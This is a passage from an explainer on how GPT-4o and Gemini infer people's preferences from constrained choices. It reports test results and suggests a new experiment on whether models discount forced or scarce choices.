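For the second row, the researchers asked GPT-4o how likely someone with each set of tastes would be to make each move, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the person liked. GPT-4o could apparently predict people's choices well enough to account for the closed restaurant, but it did not use this ability when asked directly what the person liked. Asking it to reason step by step raised the figure for the closed restaurant only to 11.9%.

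In another test, a woman called Alice chose four meals. Illness or a lack of options limited three of her choices, and for the fourth she chose Thai food, which she liked. When answering directly, the model assigned a 62.2% probability to descriptions of her as someone who likes plain or comfort food, and 4.7% to the two descriptions that matched her real tastes. With Bayes' rule, the probability of those two was 37.1%. When answering directly, the model seems to have treated constrained choices as signs of preference, as did many of the children who heard about Cody and the tall shelf.

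Alice's story is a single example with no version in which she freely chose the same meals, so it can't show how much the model discounted the constraints. The restaurant test includes that comparison. Both used GPT-4o, and newer models may do better. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still had trouble working out preferences from demonstrations of household tasks. It correctly named about 63% of preferences for particular options and 52% of preferences about the order of steps. That study did not vary constraints, so it doesn't show whether the model would discount a forced choice.

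There seems to be no published test of whether language models infer a stronger preference when the chosen item is scarce among the alternatives. A researcher could describe someone taking five items from boxes with different contents, as Squirrel did in the experiment by Kushnir's team. The items and the story would have to be new, because a model's training data may include the original experiment, and the model could repeat the result without making the inference. Varying whether the person could see into the box would also help.
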